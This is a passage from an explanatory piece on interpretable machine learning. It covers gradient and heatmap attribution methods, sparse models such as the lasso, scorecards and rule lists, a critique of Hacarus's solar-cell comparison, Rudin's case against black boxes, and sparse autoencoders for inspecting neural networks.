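A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy model, if the facts could take any value between 0 and 1, A's gradient would be 6 + 8U and U's would be 4 + 8A. For the refused applicant, A and U both equal 1, so their gradients are 14 and 12. H's gradient is 0.

These equal the slopes LIME finds in its narrowest neighbourhood. The two methods agree because the toy formula is linear in each fact taken alone. They can differ in a curved model, because LIME removes a whole fact while a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change.

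The two gradients add up to 26, which is more than her score, so they can't be shares of it. They measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each input. This suits pixels and incomes better than yes/no facts, such as whether someone missed a payment, because those can't change by a small amount.

A more serious weakness appears where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Likewise, the gradient of the lender's decision at 23, far above the threshold, is zero for every feature.

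### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spots by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, uses this formula, in which F is the model's score, x is the input and b is the baseline:

attribution of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the all-zero baseline, A and U both equal α along the way. The gradient for A is therefore 6 + 8α, which averages to 10, and the gradient for U is 4 + 8α, which averages to 8. H gets 0.

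The attributions add up to 18, as the Shapley values did. For Integrated Gradients, this property is called completeness. It holds for any smooth enough model, so users can check the arithmetic by adding up the attributions. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With 20 steps, the paper's sum gives A 10.2 and U 8.2. The total is 18.4 instead of 18, so the calculation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent.

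For the toy applicant, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from the same baseline are identical, again because the formula is linear in each fact. They can differ for other models. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

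The straight line is provably the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But the proof applies only to methods that add up gradients along a single path, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such results fix the type of method in advance. The path also runs through unrealistic inputs, such as an applicant with 0.4 of a missed payment.

### Heatmaps of images and texts

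A colour image gives a network three numbers per pixel. To draw a heatmap with Integrated Gradients, the software adds up the attributions of these three numbers and brightens or colours the pixel according to the sum. The usual baseline is a black image. The formula gives no credit to a pixel that matches the baseline, so black pixels get none, even if the network depends on their being black. LIME's image explanations are coarser, since they show the patches with the largest slopes and grey out the rest.

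Language models turn each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers. The software adds up the attributions over that list and colours the token according to the total. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. The network used "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, which is a reasonable cue, but it also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.

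*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) explains an image network's prediction using its internal layers instead of its pixels. The later layers of a convolutional network hold coarse grids, called feature maps, that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM computes how the score for a class, such as "cat", would change with each cell of each map. It averages these gradients over a map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero.

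Suppose one map has a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1. A cell where the maps hold 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and is highlighted. A cell where they hold 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to 0, so it stays blank. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 × 14 = 196 cells, which the software stretches over the full picture into a smooth, precise-looking blob.

Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marks the cat for the "cat" score and the dog for the "dog" score, while some sharper gradient methods produce nearly identical pictures for both scores. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the blob over the cat doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over any other cat, so they combine Grad-CAM with a finer method that picks out the stripes and pointed ears.

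### Where the evidence is, and what the network makes of it

Even a sharp heatmap shows only where the evidence for a prediction lies, not which property of that region the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME marked the snowy background. Such explanations were useful, since 12 of 27 graduate students suspected the snow before seeing them and 25 did afterwards. But the classifier also predicted "wolf" for other pictures with a light background at the bottom, and a mark over the snow is equally consistent with detecting snow or detecting brightness. The researchers could describe the classifier's rule because they had run it on 60 more images.

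Highlighting patches of an image can't explain a prediction based on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A heatmap also doesn't show how features combine. For the toy applicant's file, it would colour A and U separately, without showing that some points depend on having both. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

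Judging a heatmap by whether it highlights the object can penalise a correct explanation, because a network may recognise a butterfly partly from the leaf under it. To test separately whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, researchers randomise the network's parameters and see whether the heatmap changes.

### Which method a user can run

LIME only has to send inputs to a model and read the scores. A lender can therefore use it on scores bought from another company, or on an ensemble of decision trees, whose output changes in steps and whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME can be slow because it queries the model many times. On 2016 hardware, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to explain a forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, but about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

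Gradient methods require access to the network's internals, but one backward pass yields the gradients for every pixel at once, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the size of the image. In their basic forms they use no random sampling, so repeated runs agree. Developers who have their own neural network will generally do better with Integrated Gradients than with LIME, if the baseline makes sense.

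### Large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, each with its own probability, so the user must choose which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed every token of a machine translation to the words of the original sentence, using 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was so far from linear. At that rate, a 200-token answer would need 20,000 to 200,000 gradient calculations. Explaining one decisive word, such as "refuse", is much more practical. Customers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface can't compute gradients.

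If the interface returns probabilities, they can still apply LIME's procedure by deleting parts of the prompt and recording how likely the original word remains. Using larger parts reduces the number of combinations to test. A prompt divided into ten paragraphs has 1,024, few enough to run them all and avoid sampling error. However, the result shows only which paragraph mattered, not which part of it, and a prompt with missing paragraphs may no longer make sense.

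*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) computes SHAP attributions for a LegalBERT model trained to predict which human-rights articles a case involves. LegalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and about 80 per cent of the training documents were longer, so the study kept only the first and last 256 tokens of those documents. No attribution method can assign importance to the missing middle, because the model never received it.

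Training the model with an added penalty intended to reduce stereotyping didn't change its classification performance, but in all five training runs the highest-scoring tokens became worse at reproducing the prediction on their own. An arbitrary penalty of the same form had the same effect. A developer who fine-tunes a language model therefore has to check its explanations again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

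## Fitting a sparse model that is its own explanation

LIME, SHAP and gradients are used to explain a finished model that is too complex to read. A lender can instead fit a model small enough to read. Its formula or rules show exactly how it reaches each score, so the lender doesn't have to choose a baseline or a neighbourhood to explain it.

Getting a small model out of real records is the hard part. Every extra feature lets a formula fit its training data a little better, if only by chance, so ordinary fitting methods tend to keep them all. Sparse modelling adds a penalty for each feature, rule or component, and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than their penalty.

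### The lasso

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Least squares, the standard way to fit one, picks the weights that give the smallest squared errors on past records. To find the fewest features that fit well, a program would have to compare subsets of features, and there are so many of them that Someda rules this out as infeasible. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, puts a price on the size of the weights instead:

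minimise (1/2n) × Σ (actual outcome − predicted outcome)² + λ × Σ |wⱼ|

Here n is the number of records, wⱼ is the weight of feature j, and λ is the price per unit of weight.

The solution is simple if the features are uncorrelated and standardised, which means that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each weight can then be worked out separately. If least squares would give a feature the weight c, the lasso picks the w that minimises ½(w − c)² + λ|w|, which is:

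- c − λ if c is greater than λ
- 0 if c lies between −λ and λ
- c + λ if c is less than −λ

Suppose the effects estimated from a lender's records are 10 for missed payments, 8 for card use and 0.5 for short credit history, and the last is due only to which people happened to be in the data. With a threshold of λ = 3, the weights become 7, 5 and 0. Keeping the 0.5 would have reduced the error term by 0.125 but added 1.5 to the penalty.

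The zeros come from using absolute values. With a penalty of ½λw² instead, every weight would be divided by 1 + λ. The three weights would then be 2.5, 2 and 0.125, so the accidental feature would stay in the model.

The lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, so 7 and 5 understate the effects of missed payments and card use. The lender can correct this by rerunning least squares on those two features alone, which gives 10 and 8. The lender has to choose λ too, usually by checking which value gives the best predictions on records held back from the fitting. At λ = 9, only missed payments would keep a nonzero weight.

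Real features are correlated, so the program can't find all the weights in one step. It goes through the features in turn, applies the threshold to whatever effect the others leave unexplained, and repeats until the weights stop changing. Someda's example has 1,000 features, of which only 20 matter, and 100 records, far too few for least squares to give a unique answer. The method relies on most features being irrelevant. If defaults had hundreds of small causes, the lasso could still return a short list, and a reader would have no warning that it was incomplete.

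### Scorecards

A scorecard gives each fact a small whole number of points, so that a person can add them up by hand. Rudin reproduces one from RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for the best whole-number points. It estimates the chance that someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. Up to two points depend on the number of prior arrests. A prior arrest under a local ordinance adds one point, as does release between the ages of 18 and 24, while release at 40 or over subtracts one. A table converts the total into a risk, and its entries follow this formula:

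risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1 point, which gives a risk of 50 per cent, while a 45-year-old with the same record scores −1, which gives 11.9 per cent. Anyone who thinks 50 per cent is too high for a first offender can see that it comes from the age line.

Rudin says that fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights to whole numbers tends to produce inaccurate scorecards. RiskSLIM instead searches among whole-number solutions, which is a much harder computation.

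The toy lender's formula translates well into a scorecard that gives 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for high card use, then converts the total to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^((9 − points)/3)). The four kinds of applicant get 4.7, 11.9, 8.8 and 20.9 per cent instead of 5, 11, 9 and 23. The card has no separate entry for having both facts, but the conversion formula rises faster at higher totals, which recovers most of the 8-percentage-point term.

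### Rules and trees

A lender that needs only a decision can use a few if-then rules or a small decision tree. Rudin writes the aim as

minimise (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where the size is the number of rules in a list or of leaves in a tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1 per cent of the cases.

Suppose the toy lender looks for the smallest tree that imitates its existing decisions. A tree that asks only about missed payments has two leaves and makes no mistakes, so its objective value is 0.02, and any larger tree has a higher value. The resulting rule, "refuse if there is a recent missed payment", reproduces all four decisions with one feature. It also shows that this applicant would have been refused even with low card use, which the Shapley values could obscure by giving card use 8 of the 18 points.

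But the rule doesn't reproduce the scores, so a lender that sets interest rates by risk can't use it. It also stops working if the lender moves the threshold. With a threshold of 15, the right rule would be "refuse if there is a missed payment and high card use".

Older algorithms, such as CART from 1984, build a tree greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best next one, and never revise earlier choices. Suppose a decision depends on whether exactly one of two independent facts holds, and each is true half the time. Neither question alone reduces the errors, so a greedy algorithm may include neither, although a tree with both makes no errors. Rudin says that greedy methods can use 200 conditions where 5 would have been as accurate.

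GOSDT, short for generalised optimal sparse decision trees, searches for the tree with the lowest objective value. It avoids building every tree by discarding any group of trees that it can show must all have higher values than the best one found so far. The tree it finds is optimal only for the training cases and for features that have been turned into yes/no questions, so it isn't guaranteed to predict well for new applicants.

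A readable rule can still be a coincidence. Fujitsu's *For AI to be embraced it needs greater transparency and explainability* promotes Wide Learning, a product that checks all combinations of facts and keeps those with a high success rate. In its example, 60 of 100 men with driving licences bought a product, but 9 of the 10 who were also married did, so the software treats the married group as a more important finding. If that group's true purchase rate were also 60 per cent, 9 or more of the 10 would still buy about 5 per cent of the time. A search through 1,000 such groups would produce about 46 of these rules by chance. Before using one, a customer should test it on people who weren't in the original data.

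### Additive models

Linear models are easy to read but too rigid for many features. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of age in predicting reoffending. The risk should fall with age and then level off, but a linear model can only make it fall at a constant rate. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = starting value + curve₁(feature 1) + curve₂(feature 2) + …

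Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) build these curves out of many small decision trees. To explain a score, a user reads the height of each curve at the applicant's values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that this explanation of a single prediction is exact, because the model adds up the same numbers to compute its output. An EBM isn't necessarily sparse, though. A reader can follow each of 40 curves and still lose track of the whole, and Rudin's 2018 paper cites a limit of about seven items that a person can hold in mind at once.

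A purely additive model also leaves out combinations of facts. The best additive approximation to the toy model is 3 + 10A + 8U, the formula that LIME found with all cases weighted equally. It would refuse the applicant with high card use alone, whom the lender accepts. EBMs can include a few terms for pairs of features, and one such term for A and U would make the formula exact.

| Model | Neither fact | Missed payment only | High card use only | Both | Decisions matched |
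|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's formula | 5 | 11 | 9 | 23 | |
| Scorecard | 4.7 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 20.9 | 4 of 4 |
| One rule | accept | refuse | accept | refuse | 4 of 4 |
| Additive, no pairs | 3 | 13 | 11 | 21 | 3 of 4 |

### Rebuilding an image from a few parts

A single pixel means little, so a short list of pixels would not make an image model readable. Sparse coding uses small patterns instead. It cuts images into patches and learns a dictionary of patterns, so that it can rebuild any patch from only a few of them. Someda's example has 64 patterns of 8 × 8 pixels. Choosing the patterns for one patch is a lasso problem in which the patterns are the features and the patch's pixels are the outcomes to predict.

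For example, a patch of four pixels might have brightness (4, 4, 4, 8), where the 8 is a scratch, and the dictionary might contain only one part, a flat patch (1, 1, 1, 1). Without a penalty, the best fit is five times that part, because the average brightness is 5, and the residual is (−1, −1, −1, 3). The residual is largest at the scratch, so an inspector can use it to locate the defect. The three good pixels also have residuals of −1, because the scratch raised the average.

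This works only if the dictionary can't rebuild the defect. If the dictionary also contained (0, 0, 0, 1), the software could fit the patch exactly with four of each part, and the scratch would not appear in the remainder. Developers can guard against this by learning the parts from good products only. *Sparse modeling software offers novel approach to machine vision inspection* (Someda, 2020) describes a project in which Hacarus trained its inspection software, SPECTRO, on 200 images of good ceiling tiles. Someda reports 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 tiles but not how many were defective. If only 1 per cent were, a program that passed every tile would also have been 99 per cent accurate.

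SPECTRO shows its results as heat maps and anomaly scores. The remainder in the four-pixel patch shows where the image differs from the learned parts and by how much, but not whether the difference matters, so it doesn't explain why something is a defect. Someda argues that sparse modelling does explain this, whereas deep learning can detect a defect without explaining it. In the talk *Getting Started with Sparse Modeling Using spm-image*, Someda makes a more defensible claim, that the method shows which input features strongly affect the result.

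### Hacarus's solar-cell comparison

Hacarus's main evidence that sparse modelling can compete with deep learning comes from solar cells. Deitsch, Christlein and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Classification of Defective Photovoltaic Module Cells in Electroluminescence Images*, trained two classifiers to find defects in images of cells that glow when a current passes through them. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN). The other was a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that worked from visual features such as corners and edges. Hacarus compared SPECTRO with both on monocrystalline cells, which have an even surface:

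| As Hacarus reports it | SVM | CNN | SPECTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 800 | 800 | 60 |
| Training time | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 19 seconds |
| Prediction time | 8 minutes | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85% | 86% | 90% |

The first two columns don't describe a single experiment. Deitsch and colleagues trained on 1,968 cells, of which 815 were monocrystalline, and the training times of 30 minutes and 5 hours are for all 1,968. Per image, the SVM took about 0.9 seconds to train and SPECTRO about 0.3, so most of SPECTRO's advantage over the SVM in training time comes from using fewer images. The prediction times can't be compared either, because Someda doesn't say how many images SPECTRO processed in 10 seconds or on what hardware.

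The accuracy figures have a similar problem, because they may not measure the same thing. Deitsch and colleagues report that on monocrystalline cells the SVM correctly classified 83.8 per cent of functional cells and 87.3 per cent of defective ones. The average is 85.55, and the same calculation for the CNN gives 86.55. These match Hacarus's 85 and 86 if it dropped the decimals. This average counts both classes equally, whereas SPECTRO's 90 per cent may simply be the share of all cells it classified correctly. Of the 214 monocrystalline test cells that the expert had labelled with confidence, 150 were functional, so a program that labelled every cell functional would get 70 per cent of them right but average 50 per cent over the two classes.

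Someda does not say how large SPECTRO's test set was or how Hacarus chose it. Even if Hacarus had used all 259 of the original monocrystalline test cells, a result of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, about the size of the claimed lead. The 2020 article also credits the study to Cornell University, although the researchers worked in Nuremberg and Erlangen.

Hacarus left out polycrystalline cells, whose grainy surfaces are harder to inspect and on which the CNN clearly outperformed the SVM. Deitsch and colleagues also describe an earlier method that learned image parts from defect-free cells. It was 93.4 per cent accurate after training on 300 images, but it didn't distinguish harmless interruptions in the cell's thin metal lines from cracks. They concluded that such a method could find every abnormality but couldn't predict which ones would reduce power output.

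The comparison therefore doesn't show that SPECTRO is more accurate than either classifier. A fair test would train all three methods on the same 60 cells and score them on the same test set. SPECTRO may well need less data, which matters to factories that rarely produce defects. Someda, in *Sparse modelling with small datasets*, puts the minimum as low as 50 images. Deep learning has also improved since the original study. *Identifying defective solar cells in electroluminescence images using deep feature representations* reports 98.15 per cent accuracy in separating functional from defective cells on a dataset of 2,624 images, the same number as in that study.

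### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argued in a 2018 paper that a hospital rarely has to accept doubtful explanations to get more accurate diagnoses, because complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data are tables of meaningful features. If black boxes were much more accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept a doubtful explanation, and her objection that surrogate models are either redundant or sometimes wrong would matter less.

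Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm, which finds the rule list with the lowest combined error and length, produced a model with three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that this model and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms.

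The short list also reduces data-entry errors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of files with 130 factors will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of files with three factors.

But COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS with three rules shows that courts don't need a secret 130-factor tool, but not that three rules can match the best machine-learning model. To support that broader claim, Rudin relies on other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

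In 2018 FICO, the US credit-scoring company, ran a challenge that asked teams to train a black box on anonymised applications for home-equity credit and then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. It combined the features into a few themed subscores, then combined those into a final risk score. The team reported accuracy close to that of the black boxes it had tried, and FICO gave the model a special award. This is good evidence that a readable model can come close to black-box accuracy on one set of credit data with carefully prepared features, although the team ran the comparison itself.

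Rudin also argues that fixed benchmarks miss some of the benefit of a readable model. When her team predicted failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a given version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models, spotting mistakes in the records and reprocessing the data. A lender that finds an absurd rule in its scorecard can likewise correct the data behind it.

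Rudin proposed that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer has to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that this would rule out black boxes for nearly all high-stakes decisions. Such proof is hard to give, since failing to find a good interpretable model doesn't prove that there isn't one. Rudin's weaker alternative, which is much easier to enforce, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

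### Why noisy data should favour simple models

Rudin's 2025 paper tries to explain why sparse models often lose little accuracy. It starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

When outcomes are noisy, two identical applicants can differ in whether they repay. A complex model then tends to fit random variation in the training data and does worse on new cases, which leads the analyst to use simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. Simple functions can also often closely approximate complex ones, just as a smooth curve can follow the general shape of a wiggly one. If the set of good models is large enough, it should therefore contain some simple ones.

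Both steps depend on the data. Rudin says that predicting loan repayment differs from recognising a chair because repayment data are noisy, while a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, where the label is nearly certain once the input is known. Her theory therefore predicts that a sparse model will lose little accuracy on most tabular datasets, but this prediction doesn't extend to images and text.

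### What recent benchmarks found

Many results on tabular data support her view. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine alternatives. The EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a tree ensemble, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network pre-trained on tables. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap below 0.005 wouldn't matter. Making predictions for 88,413 people took the EBM 0.1 seconds and TabICL more than 19 minutes.

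Other comparisons show a loss in predictive performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model reached an AUC of 0.900 and the black box 0.917. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally. The better of the two simpler models came within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets but fell short by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

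Rudin would object that these are the wrong readable models to test. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he was comparing black boxes with linear models and greedy trees, which are much weaker than additive models and optimised trees. The objection applies to the XNNTab comparison, which included neither additive models nor optimised trees, but not to the comparison with the AUC of 0.900. XNNTab, a network that uses a sparse autoencoder, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets, though it is readable only if its learned components have clear meanings.

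*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of readable methods, covering 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. For predicting numbers, a method that searches for short equations did about as well. For yes/no outcomes, most methods performed similarly, and the researchers couldn't predict from a dataset's properties which would do best, so a lender has to try several. Methods that search for very small models, such as GOSDT, took longer to train. The study did not include black boxes, so it can't measure how much performance, if any, is lost by using a readable model. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), which tested additive models and found strong evidence against a general trade-off.

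Black-box models are also improving. *TabArena* (2025) ran 16 models on 51 tasks and found that recent neural networks match or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. An EBM that ties with XGBoost may therefore still perform worse than the best available model, and Rudin's remark that neural networks haven't "made a dent" on many noisy problems now looks less certain.

A small loss of accuracy can also matter more than it seems. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Its readable rules settled 93.5 per cent of cases, and its accuracy was 0.014 below XGBoost's, but its decisions were 9.1 per cent worse on average when mistakes were weighted by severity. About two thirds of that difference came from the 14.2 per cent of kidneys that only one of its two rule-based models could certify. A hospital could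 use the readable rules where both models agree and send the remaining cases to a person.

On images of solar cells, the SVM performed nearly as well as the CNN for uniform monocrystalline surfaces (AUCs of 0.940 and 0.952) but much worse for polycrystalline ones (0.832 and 0.938). Although simpler, the SVM wasn't readable in Rudin's sense, because its visual features were long lists of numbers. For images, Rudin prefers to build some interpretability into a neural network, for example by making it compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. She reports that this need not reduce accuracy. However, it explains less than a scorecard does, because nobody can read how the network computes the comparison.

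There is less evidence for text. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) studies the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It defines the "price of interpretability" as the drop in accuracy when the same small language model is trained on graphs of the statements in the sentences instead of on the sentences themselves. This comparison isolates the effect of the graphs well, but the graphs make only the input readable, because the judgement still comes from a network with 0.8 billion parameters.

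A lender that wants the extra accuracy can still keep the black box and explain it afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends this choice by turning explanations into predictions, which it finds are nearly as accurate as the black box on its datasets. The paper concedes that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice. It also doesn't answer Rudin's objection about individual cases, because a small average error doesn't show which applicants received a wrong explanation.

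### When several readable models fit equally well

The Rashomon effect helps Rudin's case, but it also weakens what a readable model can justify. In the toy population, high card use and short history always occur together. The records therefore can't distinguish the lender's formula from one that uses H wherever the original uses U:

score = 5 + 6A + 4H + 8AH

Both formulas are equally short and give every past applicant the same score. Depending on which formula it picked, the lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that either her high card use or her short history added to her score. A lasso can't choose between the formulas, because moving weight from one of two identical columns to the other changes neither the errors nor the penalty.

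The choice of formula matters when a new kind of applicant arrives. Someone with a missed payment, high card use and a long history gets 23 from the first formula and 11 from the second. She would be refused under both at the present threshold, but at a threshold of 15 she would get the loan under only one of them. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) calls it predictive multiplicity when equally good models give the same person different predictions.

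This can happen in real models even without identical columns. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show different patterns. One may rely on pairs of features where another uses only single features. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports the same effect with measurements from a quantum simulator. As the researchers increased the penalty on complexity, the network lost its more complicated branches but kept almost the same accuracy, so the penalty was selecting one simple model from many that worked.

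Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage. Algorithms can now list or map the good models of several kinds, including sparse trees and scorecards, so a lender can pick one that its experts find sensible or that leaves out a feature they distrust. This is a real benefit if the lender is open about the choice, but a lender could also choose the model whose reasons sound best. An auditor who receives a single scorecard should ask which others fitted equally well, and how many applicants would have got a different decision from them.

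### A readable model can still rest on a proxy

A reader can see every step of the second formula but can't tell from it that the credit-history term stands in for card use, because that connection is in the borrowers' records. The arrest rules have a more serious version of this problem. They don't mention race, but they use criminal history, which correlates with race in Rudin's data. They also predict arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

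Rudin answers that people can detect and debate such problems more easily when they can see what a model uses. A defendant's lawyer who reads a model's three rules can object to its counting prior arrests, but might never learn that a secret tool counts them. People can still see a feature without knowing what it stands for. Before treating credit history as a reason in its own right, a lender would still have to compare it with card use and with any legally protected characteristic.

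Readable models are just as exposed as other models to target leakage, in which a feature gives away the answer. A heart disease model that includes heart medication as a feature may look very accurate because doctors prescribed the drugs after the diagnosis. The cardiovascular study attributes the high accuracies reported in that field to leakage, not to the type of model. An EBM would show medication as an important feature, but it takes someone who knows when the drug was prescribed to recognise that its curve is useless for screening.

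## Finding sparse features inside a trained neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside neural networks for parts that a person can name. A lender can use this approach on a large network, which it can't read the way it reads a scorecard. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes the network's internal activity with a few active components at a time and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers usually call these components "features", although they are not inputs.

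### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron in a network combines the numbers it receives and passes on one number, its activation. If each neuron stood for one concept, people could understand a network by checking which neurons were active. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an early image network responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

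Neurons that are hard to explain briefly are common. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

One proposed reason that a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Suppose Korean text activates two neurons in the pattern (1, 0), web requests in the pattern (0, 1) and citations in the pattern (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to Korean and citations, and the second to web requests and citations. Activations of 3 and 4 could come from a citation at strength 5, or from Korean text and a web request together. This ambiguity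 rarely causes errors if few texts contain both Korean and a web request.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network. Its first half turns a layer's activity into a long list of component strengths, most of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the activity from that list. In the basic design, training minimises

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …), where x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

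Here x is the layer's activity and x̂ the rebuilt version. Each component i has a nonnegative strength aᵢ and a learned pattern dᵢ, and λ is the penalty per unit of strength. The patterns have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using longer patterns and smaller strengths. The penalty is the same as in the lasso, and the patterns play the same role as the image parts in sparse coding. Unlike in sparse coding, the first half of the autoencoder computes the strengths in one pass, without solving a new lasso problem for every text.

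For the same activations, 3 and 4, with λ = 1, the citation component's lowest total is 4.75, reached at a strength of 4.5, where the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5. Using the Korean and web-request components instead gives a total of at least 6.5, so the best description is a citation.

The rebuilt activations are 2.7 and 3.6, slightly too low, because the penalty also shrinks the strengths it doesn't set to zero. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposes a design that reduces side effects like this. Another common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest components and sets the rest to zero.

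### From a component to a tested label

An autoencoder returns numbered components without names. Getting from a trained network to a named component takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many texts and record the activity of one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder on these records, usually with far more components than the layer has numbers.
3. Collect the texts on which each component is strongest, and have a person or a language model write a label for it.
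4. Switch the component off or amplify it, and check whether the network's output changes as the label implies.

The third step shows only when a component is active. Labels can also be poor. For example, on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of components, an automatic label for one component of the model Qwen3-32B is "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle".

The fourth step tests whether the component affects the output. Researchers set the component's strength to zero or increase it, then rebuild the layer's activity and let the network continue from there. They compare the output with that of a run on rebuilt activity without the edit, so that they don't mistake rebuilding errors for effects of the component.

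Input attribution can't provide this kind of information. SHAP has to split the toy lender's 8-point term between the missed payment and the high card use. If the lender's model were a network with a component that is active only when both facts hold, switching it off would lower the refused applicant's score from 23 to 15, and the lender could report that the combination itself added 8 points. In a language model, a heatmap can only colour the words, but a component might represent a concept that no single word expresses, such as harmful intent.

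### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells tools based on this research. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service, in December 2024. The company trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Customers can adjust the components the autoencoders found to change the model's output, or use them to classify text. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.25 billion.

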